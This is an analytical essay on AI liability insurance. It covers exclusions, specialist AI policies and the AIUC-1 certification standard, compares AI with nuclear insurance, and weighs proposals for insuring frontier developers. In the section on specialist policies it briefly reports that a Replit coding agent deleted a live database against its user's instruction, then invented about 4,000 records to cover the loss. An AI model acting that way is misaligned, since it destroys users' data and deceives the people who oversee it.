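Firms have known for decades that they should update software promptly and switch off services they don't need, and both measures still rank near the top in the studies. But an insurer can't turn that advice into a fixed rule, because the meaning of "promptly" changes and each network has different services to switch off. Annual policies let insurers revise their conditions faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and continuous scanning lets them warn clients even sooner. An insurer that relies on last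 year's questionnaire has neither advantage, but it may cost the insurer less to keep a client than to check the client's security.

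## AI insurance in the United States, Europe and China

Most companies that use AI have never bought AI insurance. If a system causes a loss, they expect their ordinary liability or cyber policies to pay, much as Merck relied on its property policies after the NotPetya cyberattack. Some insurers now want the right to exclude AI from those policies. A few specialists sell separate AI cover and test the systems they insure, so they are the most likely insurers to apply a safety standard from one country in another.

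### Policies that do not mention AI

Suppose a travel company in Boston uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to advise customers on visas. The agent gets the rules wrong, hundreds of customers miss their flights, and the company claims on its professional liability policy, which does not mention AI. According to National Law Review, an insurer might argue that relying on an AI system's output is not a professional service. General liability policies cover accidents, and an insurer may also dispute whether harm from an AI system is one. Chubb, a large insurer, warns buyers that a single AI incident can trigger several policies, leading to disputes over which should pay.

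*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover of this kind. The figure comes from the broker Aon, which employs three of the report's 37 authors. Others work for insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The lead author, Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports the criticism that AIUC would profit from more demand for specialist cover.

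The figure can only be a rough estimate, because insurers know little about how their clients use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and concluded that underwriters collect little data on this, according to CSIS. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the contrast suggests that some underwriters are too optimistic.

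An insurer that doesn't know whether a client uses an AI agent can't charge more for a dangerous agent or require tests. The client can still show its existing policy to customers and lenders who ask for proof of insurance. As long as silent cover, in which a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, remains normal, a company can ignore every AI insurer's safety standard and still be insured.

### Permission to exclude AI

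The Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text, images or code. Insurance Journal describes what each one removes:

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses from generative AI that it removes |
|---|---|---|
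| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, so a company whose chatbot defamed a competitor could lose its cover under either of the first two forms. The definition of generative AI does not distinguish between a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that moves money. Verisk is considering further exclusions for agents and other kinds of AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

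The American insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion in 2025 for three other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and professionals. It bars claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and claims that arise because a client failed to notice that someone else's material came from an AI system. CSIS points out that, under this wording, a company could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that it had used AI.

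More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. One motive is litigation. Insurance Journal cites a study in which American lawsuits over AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though the percentage is so large partly because there were few lawsuits in 2021.

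But the 80% is a share of requests, so it does not measure how many businesses have lost cover. AIG told reporters that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically but has no current plans to use this one. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. According to TechInformed, Aon says insurers apply exclusions case by case. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt some version rapidly in most types of policy, but says competition may discourage the broadest wording. No leading court case has yet settled how broadly the exclusions apply.

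In October 2026 Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so. Because Marsh is so large, an insurer that ignored the letter could lose a lot of business to competitors. Marsh conceded that AI agents making their own decisions create new risks, which brokers, insurers and clients would have to work out together.

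Excluding AI from an insurance policy does not by itself make anyone safer. A company that loses cover may stop using AI, carry on uninsured or buy a separate policy, and only a separate policy involves an insurer who might check its systems. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a German reinsurer that sells such policies, predicts that companies will buy back the cover they lose. If so, exclusions could put pressure on companies to meet the specialist insurers' safety conditions, which is lacking now.

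### Berliner's nine criteria

Whether the specialists can meet that demand depends partly on whether AI risks are insurable. Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied these criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an international association of insurers.

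| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | One failure may disrupt services widely |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and reputational damage can be large |
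| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Few data so far |
| Information asymmetry | Clients who know little more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify how clients manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that clients can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to satisfy buyers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
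| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are changing |

The first five criteria are actuarial, the next two concern the market and the last two concern society. Jia and colleagues used three grades, the worst of which indicates a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. Only actuarial criteria received the worst grade. High prices, low limits and unsettled law are therefore lesser obstacles in their view, though they stress that such grading is subjective.

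CSIS counts three outright failures but lists them inconsistently. Both of its lists include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but the third failure is loss frequency in one list and average loss in the other. In their own summary, Jia and colleagues emphasise large potential losses and the difficulty of verifying how businesses manage AI. They expect loss frequency to become less of a problem in the medium term, as more losses occur.

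AI risk is hard to price because losses vary so widely. CSIS compares Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy and cost the airline CAD 812, with the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25m after criminals impersonated its executives with AI-generated video. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright case. An insurer would learn almost nothing about the next claim by averaging these three losses.

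Adverse selection, a form of information asymmetry, already appears in survey data. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for generative AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Demand was higher among businesses that used AI most often and those that had suffered severe failures, which are the customers insurers should worry about most. Respondents were not committing to buy, so actual sales may be much lower.

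### Are the fears exaggerated?

Kenneth Abraham, one of the sceptics of regulation by insurance, and the law professor Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk.

CSIS concedes that the insurers CFC and Coalition, as well as AIUC, began to write explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without government help. But it argues that its proposals, which include government licensing of outside verifiers, would develop the market years sooner. The non-profit Fathom, which developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the project, and a Fathom employee co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

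Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about insurability, that gives little reason to expect insurers to improve safety. Berliner's criteria concern whether insurers can sell cover profitably, and cyber insurers made good profits for years while asking few questions. To harmonise safety practices, insurers would have to set similar safety conditions and check that they are met, but an insurance market can flourish without this.

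### What the specialists sell

The dedicated policies differ in what makes them pay. The limits in the table are the highest that each seller offers one client.

| Seller | What the policy responds to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A system's measured performance falls below an agreed level | $50m |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from a model's errors, underperformance or breaches of regulation | $25m |
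| Testudo | A legal claim over a company's use of generative AI | – |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents that meet its safety standard | $50m |
| PICC, a Chinese state-controlled insurer | A formal claim that AI content infringed copyright, portrait rights or reputation | – |

Munich Re has offered its policy since 2018, and one of the systems it insures screens mortgage applications. Suppose a lender and Munich Re agree that such a tool should misjudge no more than 3% of 10,000 applications, and it misjudges 5%. If the policy paid $5,000 for each of the 200 extra errors, the lender would receive $1m without having to sue. Munich Re's experts assess the system beforehand and base the price on its error rate, so a more accurate tool should cost less to insure.

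Testudo, a British company, insures medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI, but its policy pays out only if they are sued. If a flawed mortgage tool harmed people who never sued, Munich Re's policy would pay out but Testudo's would not. Munich Re's policy therefore encourages companies to make their AI accurate, while Testudo's encourages them to avoid lawsuits.

An average error rate is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because an agent could perform well on thousands of routine tasks and still cause one. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database after its user told it to change nothing, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss.

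Insurance limits of $25m to $50m may suit an ordinary deployer, but they are far below what a frontier developer might owe. They are also too low to give even a large deployer much reason to prevent a multibillion-dollar accident.

Some cover is also unavailable to the most common customers, companies that use AI models built by others. The French insurer AXA XL sells an AI extension to its cyber policy, but mainly to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A company that simply uses ChatGPT may not qualify, according to Jia and colleagues. Underwriters can more easily check a model that the client controls.

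Other insurers have added AI to existing products. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy. Underwriters at Beazley, the insurer with unusually good cyber results, now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Such questions could spread a minimum set of precautions to many more firms than the specialist insurers reach, but cyber insurers' experience with questionnaires suggests the answers may be unreliable.

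### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC combines a safety standard, audits and insurance in one business, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched. The standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that businesses deploy. AIUC's co-founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

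Suppose a Spanish software company sells airlines a customer-service agent and wants AIUC's insurance. To reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, the company needs safeguards such as filters that check the agent's answers against source documents. The agent should also cite its sources so that passengers can check them. An outside evaluator then tests the agent, for instance by trying to make it invent a refund, as Air Canada's chatbot did, or disclose someone else's booking.

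The agent must reach set scores in quarterly tests to be certified. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, because agents and the methods of attacking them change quickly. This is a much closer check than most cyber insurers make, and far more frequent than the special survey a ship undergoes every five years.

AIUC makes certification a condition of its insurance, so the Spanish company could not buy the policy if its agent failed certification. It is less clear whether certified firms pay less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers use test scores in setting premiums, but doesn't show that this happens. CSIS identifies only one policyholder, ElevenLabs, a maker of synthetic voices, which became a named policyholder in February 2026. One customer is too few to show that AIUC-1 has led firms in different countries to adopt the same safety practices.

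The standard also has competitors, such as STAR for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares the standard with three others, including one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Standard | Revised | Offers certification | Sets a minimum test score | Approach to hallucinations |
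|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Every few years | Yes | No | General duty to define and document checks |
| NIST's AI framework | Every few years | No | No | Names the risk and suggests safeguards |
| STAR for AI | – | Yes | No | General check on outputs |
| AIUC-1 | Quarterly | Yes | Yes | Specific safeguards and outside tests |

The paper discloses that three of its authors work for AIUC and says they tried to limit this conflict of interest by comparing only the published texts. It also acknowledges that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and constantly changing. The comparison covers what each standard requires, not whether firms that follow it cause less harm.

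American law also influences which standard insurers might choose. When US courts decide what precautions were reasonable, they prefer NIST's cybersecurity standard and rarely refer to ISO's. The paper predicts the same for AI, so it recommends that any standard insurers adopt fit NIST's framework. This would help an insurer defend a client in a US court, but it may matter much less in Germany.

AIUC-1 contains no controls for model providers or cloud companies, so it does not cover the frontier developer whose model the agent uses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a model provider, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the business market and one fault could produce thousands of claims. The Spanish company would have to improve its agent, but its insurer would require nothing of the company that trained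 the model. In the opening section's example, by contrast, a hospital group's insurer caused a developer to test its model through a chain of contracts.

Even applying such an exclusion would be difficult. If the airline agent invents a refund, the model may be at fault or the Spanish company may have configured it badly, and without detailed logs insurers often cannot tell which. Insurers who want to enforce the exclusion therefore have a reason to require logs, which would at least help them learn from failures.

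### Does certification reduce harm?

No independent study appears to have compared losses at certified and uncertified firms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that the use of advanced AI grew much faster than recorded incidents between 2023 and 2025, but it warns that its incident data are noisy. The finding also covers the whole market, most of which has no connection to AIUC-1.

Performance tests should bring some benefit because they measure how well an agent's safeguards work, while a questionnaire covers only whether it has them. Regular testing should find faults that occur often, and a firm that needs the certificate will have to fix them.

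Tests are much less informative about rare failures. An agent that makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 test conversations could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, since an agent with that rate would have roughly a one in 20 chance of passing all 1,000. With a million customers a year, that rate would produce 3,000 serious failures. Ruling out a one-in-a-million disaster in the same way would take about three million tests, which would help only if they resembled what customers do.

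AIUC's incentives are also mixed. Like the shipowners' clubs, it may have to pay for dangers it overlooks. But the Lloyd's market backs AIUC, and the more of each loss other insurers bear, the less AIUC would lose through a lenient certificate. It would also sell fewer policies if too many agents failed certification.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points to a precedent with a longer record. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to study the fire risks of electricity. A century later, the laboratory wrote a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the national electrical code began to require them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from about 63,000 in 1996 to 46,000 in 2019. Wiring and appliances also improved in other ways, so the devices do not explain the whole decline. Although insurers founded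 the laboratory, builders had to install the devices because states and cities enact the code as law.

### One agent under several legal systems

An American insurer generally needs state regulators to approve its standard wording, so it may be able to use an exclusion in Florida but not in another state. Each regulator sees only the filings in its own state, and CSIS reports that nobody has compiled a national overview. These regulators monitor insurers' solvency and protect consumers. They do not generally decide which risks an insurer must accept, let alone which AI safety tests it should demand.

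The European Union planned to regulate both the prevention of AI harms and compensation for them. It enacted the AI Act, which sets safety duties, but in 2025 it withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered compensation. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into other regulated products.

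The EU updated its product liability rules in 2024 to include software and AI systems. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor whom CSIS quotes, argues that the reform keeps the limitations that made the old rules largely ineffective. CSIS expects victims to keep relying mostly on national law, and Italy has already added its own AI statute. In the United Kingdom, AI systems mostly do not count as products, so an injured person usually has to prove negligence. An insurer covering the same medical AI agent in Milan and Manchester would therefore face different chances of having to pay a claim.

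CSIS argues that Europe and the United States have ended up in much the same position, with private contracts determining who bears AI losses. This is broadly true of compensation but less so of prevention, because the EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. AXA XL's AI extension covers some liabilities under the Act, so European demand for AI cover comes partly from regulation.

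China's government uses insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. On March 2, 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors. The four bodies called for specialised policies and a national system of risk reserves, starting in three pilot regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. CSIS reports that premiums for technology insurance grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with roughly 7% for the whole insurance industry.

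A state that wants companies to adopt AI quickly may prefer insurers to accept more risk. The Chinese measures that CSIS describes increase the supply of insurance, which could protect businesses and the people they harm without making any AI system safer. The measures could also let the state impose safety conditions through insurers it controls, but these would not come from market forces alone.

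The same AI product may therefore be insurable in one country but not in another. PICC is piloting cover for claims that AI content has damaged someone's reputation, while Verisk's forms let American insurers exclude such claims. A company operating in both China and the United States might need a separate policy for its American business, with its own questions and tests.

Demand also differs between countries. Jia and colleagues found that businesses in China and the United States used generative AI more, and were more willing to pay for cover, than those in Germany, France and Japan. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine says that insurers outside Western countries may have few local incidents to learn from, and that some firms in those markets prefer to see what their peers do first. Insurers there have less data for setting conditions and fewer customers who would accept them.

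### Have reinsurers set a common standard?

Reinsurers could override these national differences, as they did with war cover in the Persian Gulf. Little public evidence suggests that they have done so for AI safety. CSIS says that reinsurance treaties, the contracts between reinsurers and insurers, already take account of AI, but it gives no example of a treaty that requires clients to test their systems. Such terms may exist without being public, since these contracts are usually confidential.

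*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that reinsurers make insurers report their exposure to AI, use consistent wording, exclude the losses most likely to strike many clients at once, and recognise robust safety standards. Several of its authors work in the industry that would have to carry out these recommendations. In March 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote that reinsurers still had to develop ways to cover "correlated, borderless exposures", according to the Royal Gazette (2026).

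Insurers in the United States have begun to harmonise some of their wording. Tokio Marine and the Canadian group Fairfax are among the insurers that have filed for AI exclusions there. These filings apply to American policies, so they do not affect a Japanese company insured in Tokyo. Like the Gulf exclusions, the shared wording only removes cover.

Lloyd's of London may be best placed to spread a standard. Two Lloyd's syndicates back Armilla, and Testudo and AIUC also have ties to the market. If Lloyd's required one set of tests for AI policies, it could influence three of the four specialists that sell to Western companies. For now they use different triggers, and only AIUC is known to require AIUC-1. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that Lloyd's or British regulators set a date for ending silent AI cover, as Lloyd's did for cyber risks in 2019. Insurers would then have to find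 out which clients use AI, but they could still exclude the risk instead of asking those clients to reduce it.

Munich Re is a global reinsurer that also examines AI systems itself, so it could apply the same methods to a hospital in Brazil and a bank in Germany. But it agrees a separate performance target with each client, so two of its customers may have to meet different standards.

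## Nuclear insurers and the proposals to copy them for AI

The AI policies now on sale mostly cover businesses that use models, not the frontier developers that train them, and none would cover much of the losses from a catastrophe. Proposals to insure frontier developers usually borrow from American nuclear power. Insurers have inspected American reactors for decades, and no commercial reactor there has melted down since 1979, which makes this the strongest precedent for insurers helping to prevent rare disasters. But a government regulator and the industry's own inspection body also oversee the reactors, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed to that record.

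### Who inspects a reactor

A utility with a single reactor in Ohio would buy liability insurance, which covers harm to the public, from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies. It would insure the plant itself with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual. ANI also reinsures part of NEIL's cover and reinsures liability pools in other countries.

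ANI's engineers inspect the plant and give it a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and with a safety index from the industry's own inspectors. ANI can evidently tell good plants from bad ones, though its engineers may partly rely on the NRC's reports.

The surcharge itself is probably a weak incentive. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1m in 2025, so a hypothetical 20% surcharge would cost $220,000 a year. The regulator, unlike ANI, can shut a reactor down, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses more than four times that amount in revenue every day it is shut.

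The industry inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO's teams, which include engineers from other utilities, examine and grade plants. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of its member companies but not with the public. The head of a badly run utility therefore has to face peers who know about it and have good reason to care, because another accident could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. NEIL also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

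Peer pressure has not always been enough. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant before, without getting its management to change. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter that helped force out the company's leaders.

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led operators to set up an international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. Its members run nearly all the world's commercial reactors, including those in the United States, Russia and China. Engineers from one country review plants in another and report in confidence to the operator. WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, and the owner of the Fukushima reactors was a member when they melted down in 2011. WANO then made its reviews broader and more frequent. It does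 not sell insurance, but it remains one of the few organisations through which firms from rival powers let one another inspect dangerous equipment.

### How much credit insurers deserve

Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The decline is real, but the evidence on its causes includes little about insurers.

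In *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (1992), James Taylor, then the NRC's most senior staff member, estimated how close each mishap from 1969 to 1990 had come to damaging a reactor's core. A few very serious events dominated the estimated risk in the 1970s, and the 1980s had no comparable events. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, for example, accounted for 93% of the estimated risk in 1975.

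Taylor's staff attributed much of the improvement to changes that the NRC had required after Three Mile Island. Improvements had made one backup cooling system five to 100 times more reliable. They also credited INPO, which had helped to reduce unplanned automatic shutdowns to about 1.6 per reactor in 1990. They concluded that the shares due to the NRC, INPO and individual utilities "cannot be measured". They did not list insurers among the causes, although a regulator's staff may be inclined to credit regulation.

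Utilities also had their own money at stake. ANI and its partners eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, by the NRC's count. The clean-up was likely to cost about $1bn, and the owner had only $300m of property insurance. *Coping with nuclear power risks*, a paper from the utilities' research institute, argued that a company's interest in protecting its plant generally matches the public's interest in safety. The institute had an obvious reason to say so, but the figures support it. An AI developer has less of this incentive, because a model can cause great harm to strangers without being damaged itself.

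Insurers may have contributed through ANI's inspections and NEIL's use of INPO grades. However, every American nuclear plant has to carry nuclear insurance, so there are no uninsured reactors for comparison. The NRC and INPO also oversee every plant.

### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout also argues that nuclear insurers judged the danger better than the government did. In 1975 a government report put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). Trout says insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400, and that their pricing was remarkably accurate "at least as early as the 1970s".

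Trout took that figure from a 1981 study, which inferred it from insurers' premiums; the insurers never published it. ANI's average premium that year was $380,000 per reactor, which left $266,000 for claims after expenses of 30%. If a serious accident cost ANI $92.5m, the premiums would cover one about every 350 reactor-years. The study repeated the calculation for other policies, adjusted for refunds and investment income, and estimated about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

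Those premiums date from two years after Three Mile Island, so they are not evidence that insurers predicted the accident. By then large American reactors had run for 416 reactor-years with one such accident, which is almost the same rate as the insurers' estimate. The two estimates also cover different events, since the government's was for a melted core and the insurers' was for several kinds of expensive accident.

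*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) provides a fairer test because it uses premiums from 1973. Insurers then charged $1,000 for each additional $1m of cover above $40m. About $580 of that was available for claims, which implies odds of 1 in 1,700. For a loss the size of Three Mile Island, the premiums implied odds of about 1 in 1,060. The accident happened after roughly 500 reactor-years, so insurers had been too optimistic by a factor of two. The government's report implied odds of 1 in 33,000 for an accident that costly, which was wrong by a factor of 66.

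Insurers therefore did much better than the government, but the evidence is a single accident. They may also have been partly lucky. Wood reports that the manager of the insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1m of cover, so the price may have been the least that insurers would accept for any remote risk rather than a judgment about reactors.

Trout cites Taylor's report as proof that the insurers' figure was more accurate, but Taylor was tracking a trend and warned that the absolute numbers were very uncertain. An estimate in an NRC notice (1982) supports the claim better. Based on mishaps between 1969 and 1979, it put the rate of severe core damage at between one per 590 and one per 220 reactor-years. INPO replied that this rate was 30 times too high, according to a letter released by the NRC (1983). INPO had counted the reactors' operating years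 up to 1982 but left out mishaps from the last few of those years. An industry-run body can inspect individual plants rigorously and still underestimate the industry's overall risk.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not offer enough. The act now arranges compensation in layers. The amounts below are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures as of July 2025.

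| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | ANI | $500m per site |
| Charges after an accident | Reactor owners, up to about $158m per reactor | About $15bn from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, up to about $7.9m per reactor | About $0.75bn |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed sum |

If an accident in Ohio caused $10bn of harm to the public, ANI would pay the first $500m. Reactor owners would share the other $9.5bn at $100m per reactor, so a company with ten reactors in other states would owe $1bn. Shipowners share large claims in a similar way, but their clubs rely much more on reinsurers.

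The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that every reactor of at least 100 megawatts pays the same amount. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) objects that capping liability and pooling the risk leaves an operator no financial reason to deal with hazards specific to its own plant. This is overstated, since ANI's surcharges vary by plant and the operator could lose the reactor. Because owners share the bill, they also have a reason to support strict inspections of one another. But the objection is right about the largest accidents, because once claims exceed about $16bn, a worse accident adds nothing to the owners' liability.

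### What was private and what was law

*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes nuclear insurance as a partnership between the federal government, insurers and power companies. Private firms formed ANI, NEIL and INPO, which employ the inspectors, but the law established most of the rest of the system.

In the United States, a utility must carry liability insurance to keep its licence to run a reactor. The Price-Anderson Act also directs claims to the operator's insurance, so that insurers need not argue over which supplier was at fault, and caps total liability. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a utility cannot rely on them instead. Since the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also required $1.06bn of property insurance at each site, which only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited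 (NEIL) sells.

The private market was small without this help. In 1957 insurers would cover only $60m, so the government added $500m at low rates and Congress capped liability at the $560m total. Trout notes that ANI's maximum cover has not grown substantially in real terms since then. INPO and WANO are closer to private ordering because no statute created them. But an American utility that ignored INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC.

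Frontier developers need no comparable licence, and courts have barely begun to settle who is liable when a model causes harm.

### What frontier developers can buy

OpenAI's insurance is reportedly limited to about $300m, according to CSIS. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, which it is funding with its own money. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by the Hindustan Times, that the largest developers may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit when buyers are worried, so the estimate may be high. But the head of one of them, Testudo, said developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover that "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

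Trout's conversations with insurers suggest why. A few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the limit, so $300m of cover would cost $18m to $30m a year. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500m. He also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so OpenAI's $300m of cover might pay nothing in the disasters that worry people most.

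A rich developer can instead use a captive, which is an insurer it owns. Suppose Google pays its captive a $100m premium and a model then causes $1bn of insured harm. The captive pays the claims, but Google's shareholders bear the loss, as they would have without a policy. The captive's managers also answer to the company they are supposed to check. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer may ask questions, but only about the part of the risk it takes. The shipowners' clubs also use a captive, but they own it jointly, so each has reason to worry about the others' losses.

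### When thousands of customers share a model

Correlated losses would make cover expensive even if the insurer understood AI well, because the insurer would need enough capital for the worst year. Suppose it covers 5,000 businesses for $2m each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 50 claims a year, costing $100m. In the worst year out of 200, it would face about 70 claims costing $140m, so it needs roughly $40m of spare capital.

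Now suppose that half the risk comes from a model they all use. Each year, each business has a 0.5% chance of a failure of its own, and there is a 1% chance that a fault in the model causes claims at half the businesses at once. The average is unchanged, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer faces about 2,500 claims and has to pay $5bn.

| | Independent failures | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
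| Average yearly claims | $100m | $100m |
| Spare capital needed | $40m | About $4.9bn |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $3m | About $390m |
| Premium per customer, before expenses | About $21,000 | About $98,000 |

When an insurer doubles its number of independent customers, it needs only about 40% more spare capital, so each customer becomes cheaper to insure. This doesn't work if the new customers use the same AI model as the existing ones, because they could all have losses at once and the insurer would need twice the capital. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic.

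Nuclear accidents are easier to pool than AI accidents because a failure in Ohio does not usually damage a reactor in Texas, and 94 other reactors can help to pay. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If five of them had to raise $15bn, the amount in Price-Anderson's second layer, each would owe $3bn, and the accident might already have bankrupted one of them. A single method of attack might also work on several companies' models, leaving all the pool's members with claims in the same year.

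### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout prefers a law that would require only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need cover of about $2bn or more. Insurers could not exclude infrastructure failures or biological, chemical and nuclear harms, and a developer could not use its own captive insurer. Trout hopes developers would respond by forming a mutual like NEIL. If they refused, the government could force insurers into a joint pool like ANI, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

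A mutual has several attractions. It would return surplus premiums to its members, and they could lend it engineers, which would ease the shortage of expertise among insurers. A member would have to satisfy an organisation that its competitors partly control. Developers that want to reassure investors might also value the mutual's approval.

But few developers would be likely to join unless they had to. The richest can already bear large losses, and a careful developer would not want to share the losses of a reckless one. Members would have to show details of their models to competitors. American utilities had less to lose from this when they founded INPO, because most had local monopolies. Wolak and Taylor warn that changes in the electricity industry since then have created new challenges for regulating its risks.

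Trout agrees that a mutual is unlikely to form by default. In his shorter article, he suggests that the government could start by endorsing one, since American insurers already have some protection from competition law. That protection does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. A developer that it turned away for good reason could keep training models unless the law required insurance for training.

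### Catastrophe bonds and a state backstop

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on data, standards and monitoring. For the worst risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or systems that escape human control, it suggests adding a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

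A catastrophe bond brings in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up, say, $500m and earn high interest. If a specified disaster happens, they forfeit some or all of the money to help cover the losses. Google's parent company has used such bonds for earthquake cover. Developers might buy this protection voluntarily, and investors in many countries could supply it. But seismologists can measure an earthquake within minutes, while lawyers might argue for years over whether an AI system caused a blackout. Bondholders also have little ability to inspect a developer. They could refuse to lend unless an outside body had tested its models, but the bond itself only transfers losses and does not prevent them.

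With a state backstop, the government pays once private insurance runs out. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one for AI, modelled on Price-Anderson, largely so that a lack of insurance does not slow AI adoption. Developers would readily accept cheap public cover, but they might then take less care, a risk Trout warns of when backstops are badly designed. Wood's findings are another reason for caution. Congress shielded reactor owners because it assumed that private insurers were exaggerating the danger, but Three Mile Island suggested that the insurers had underestimated it.

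### Harm too large to compensate

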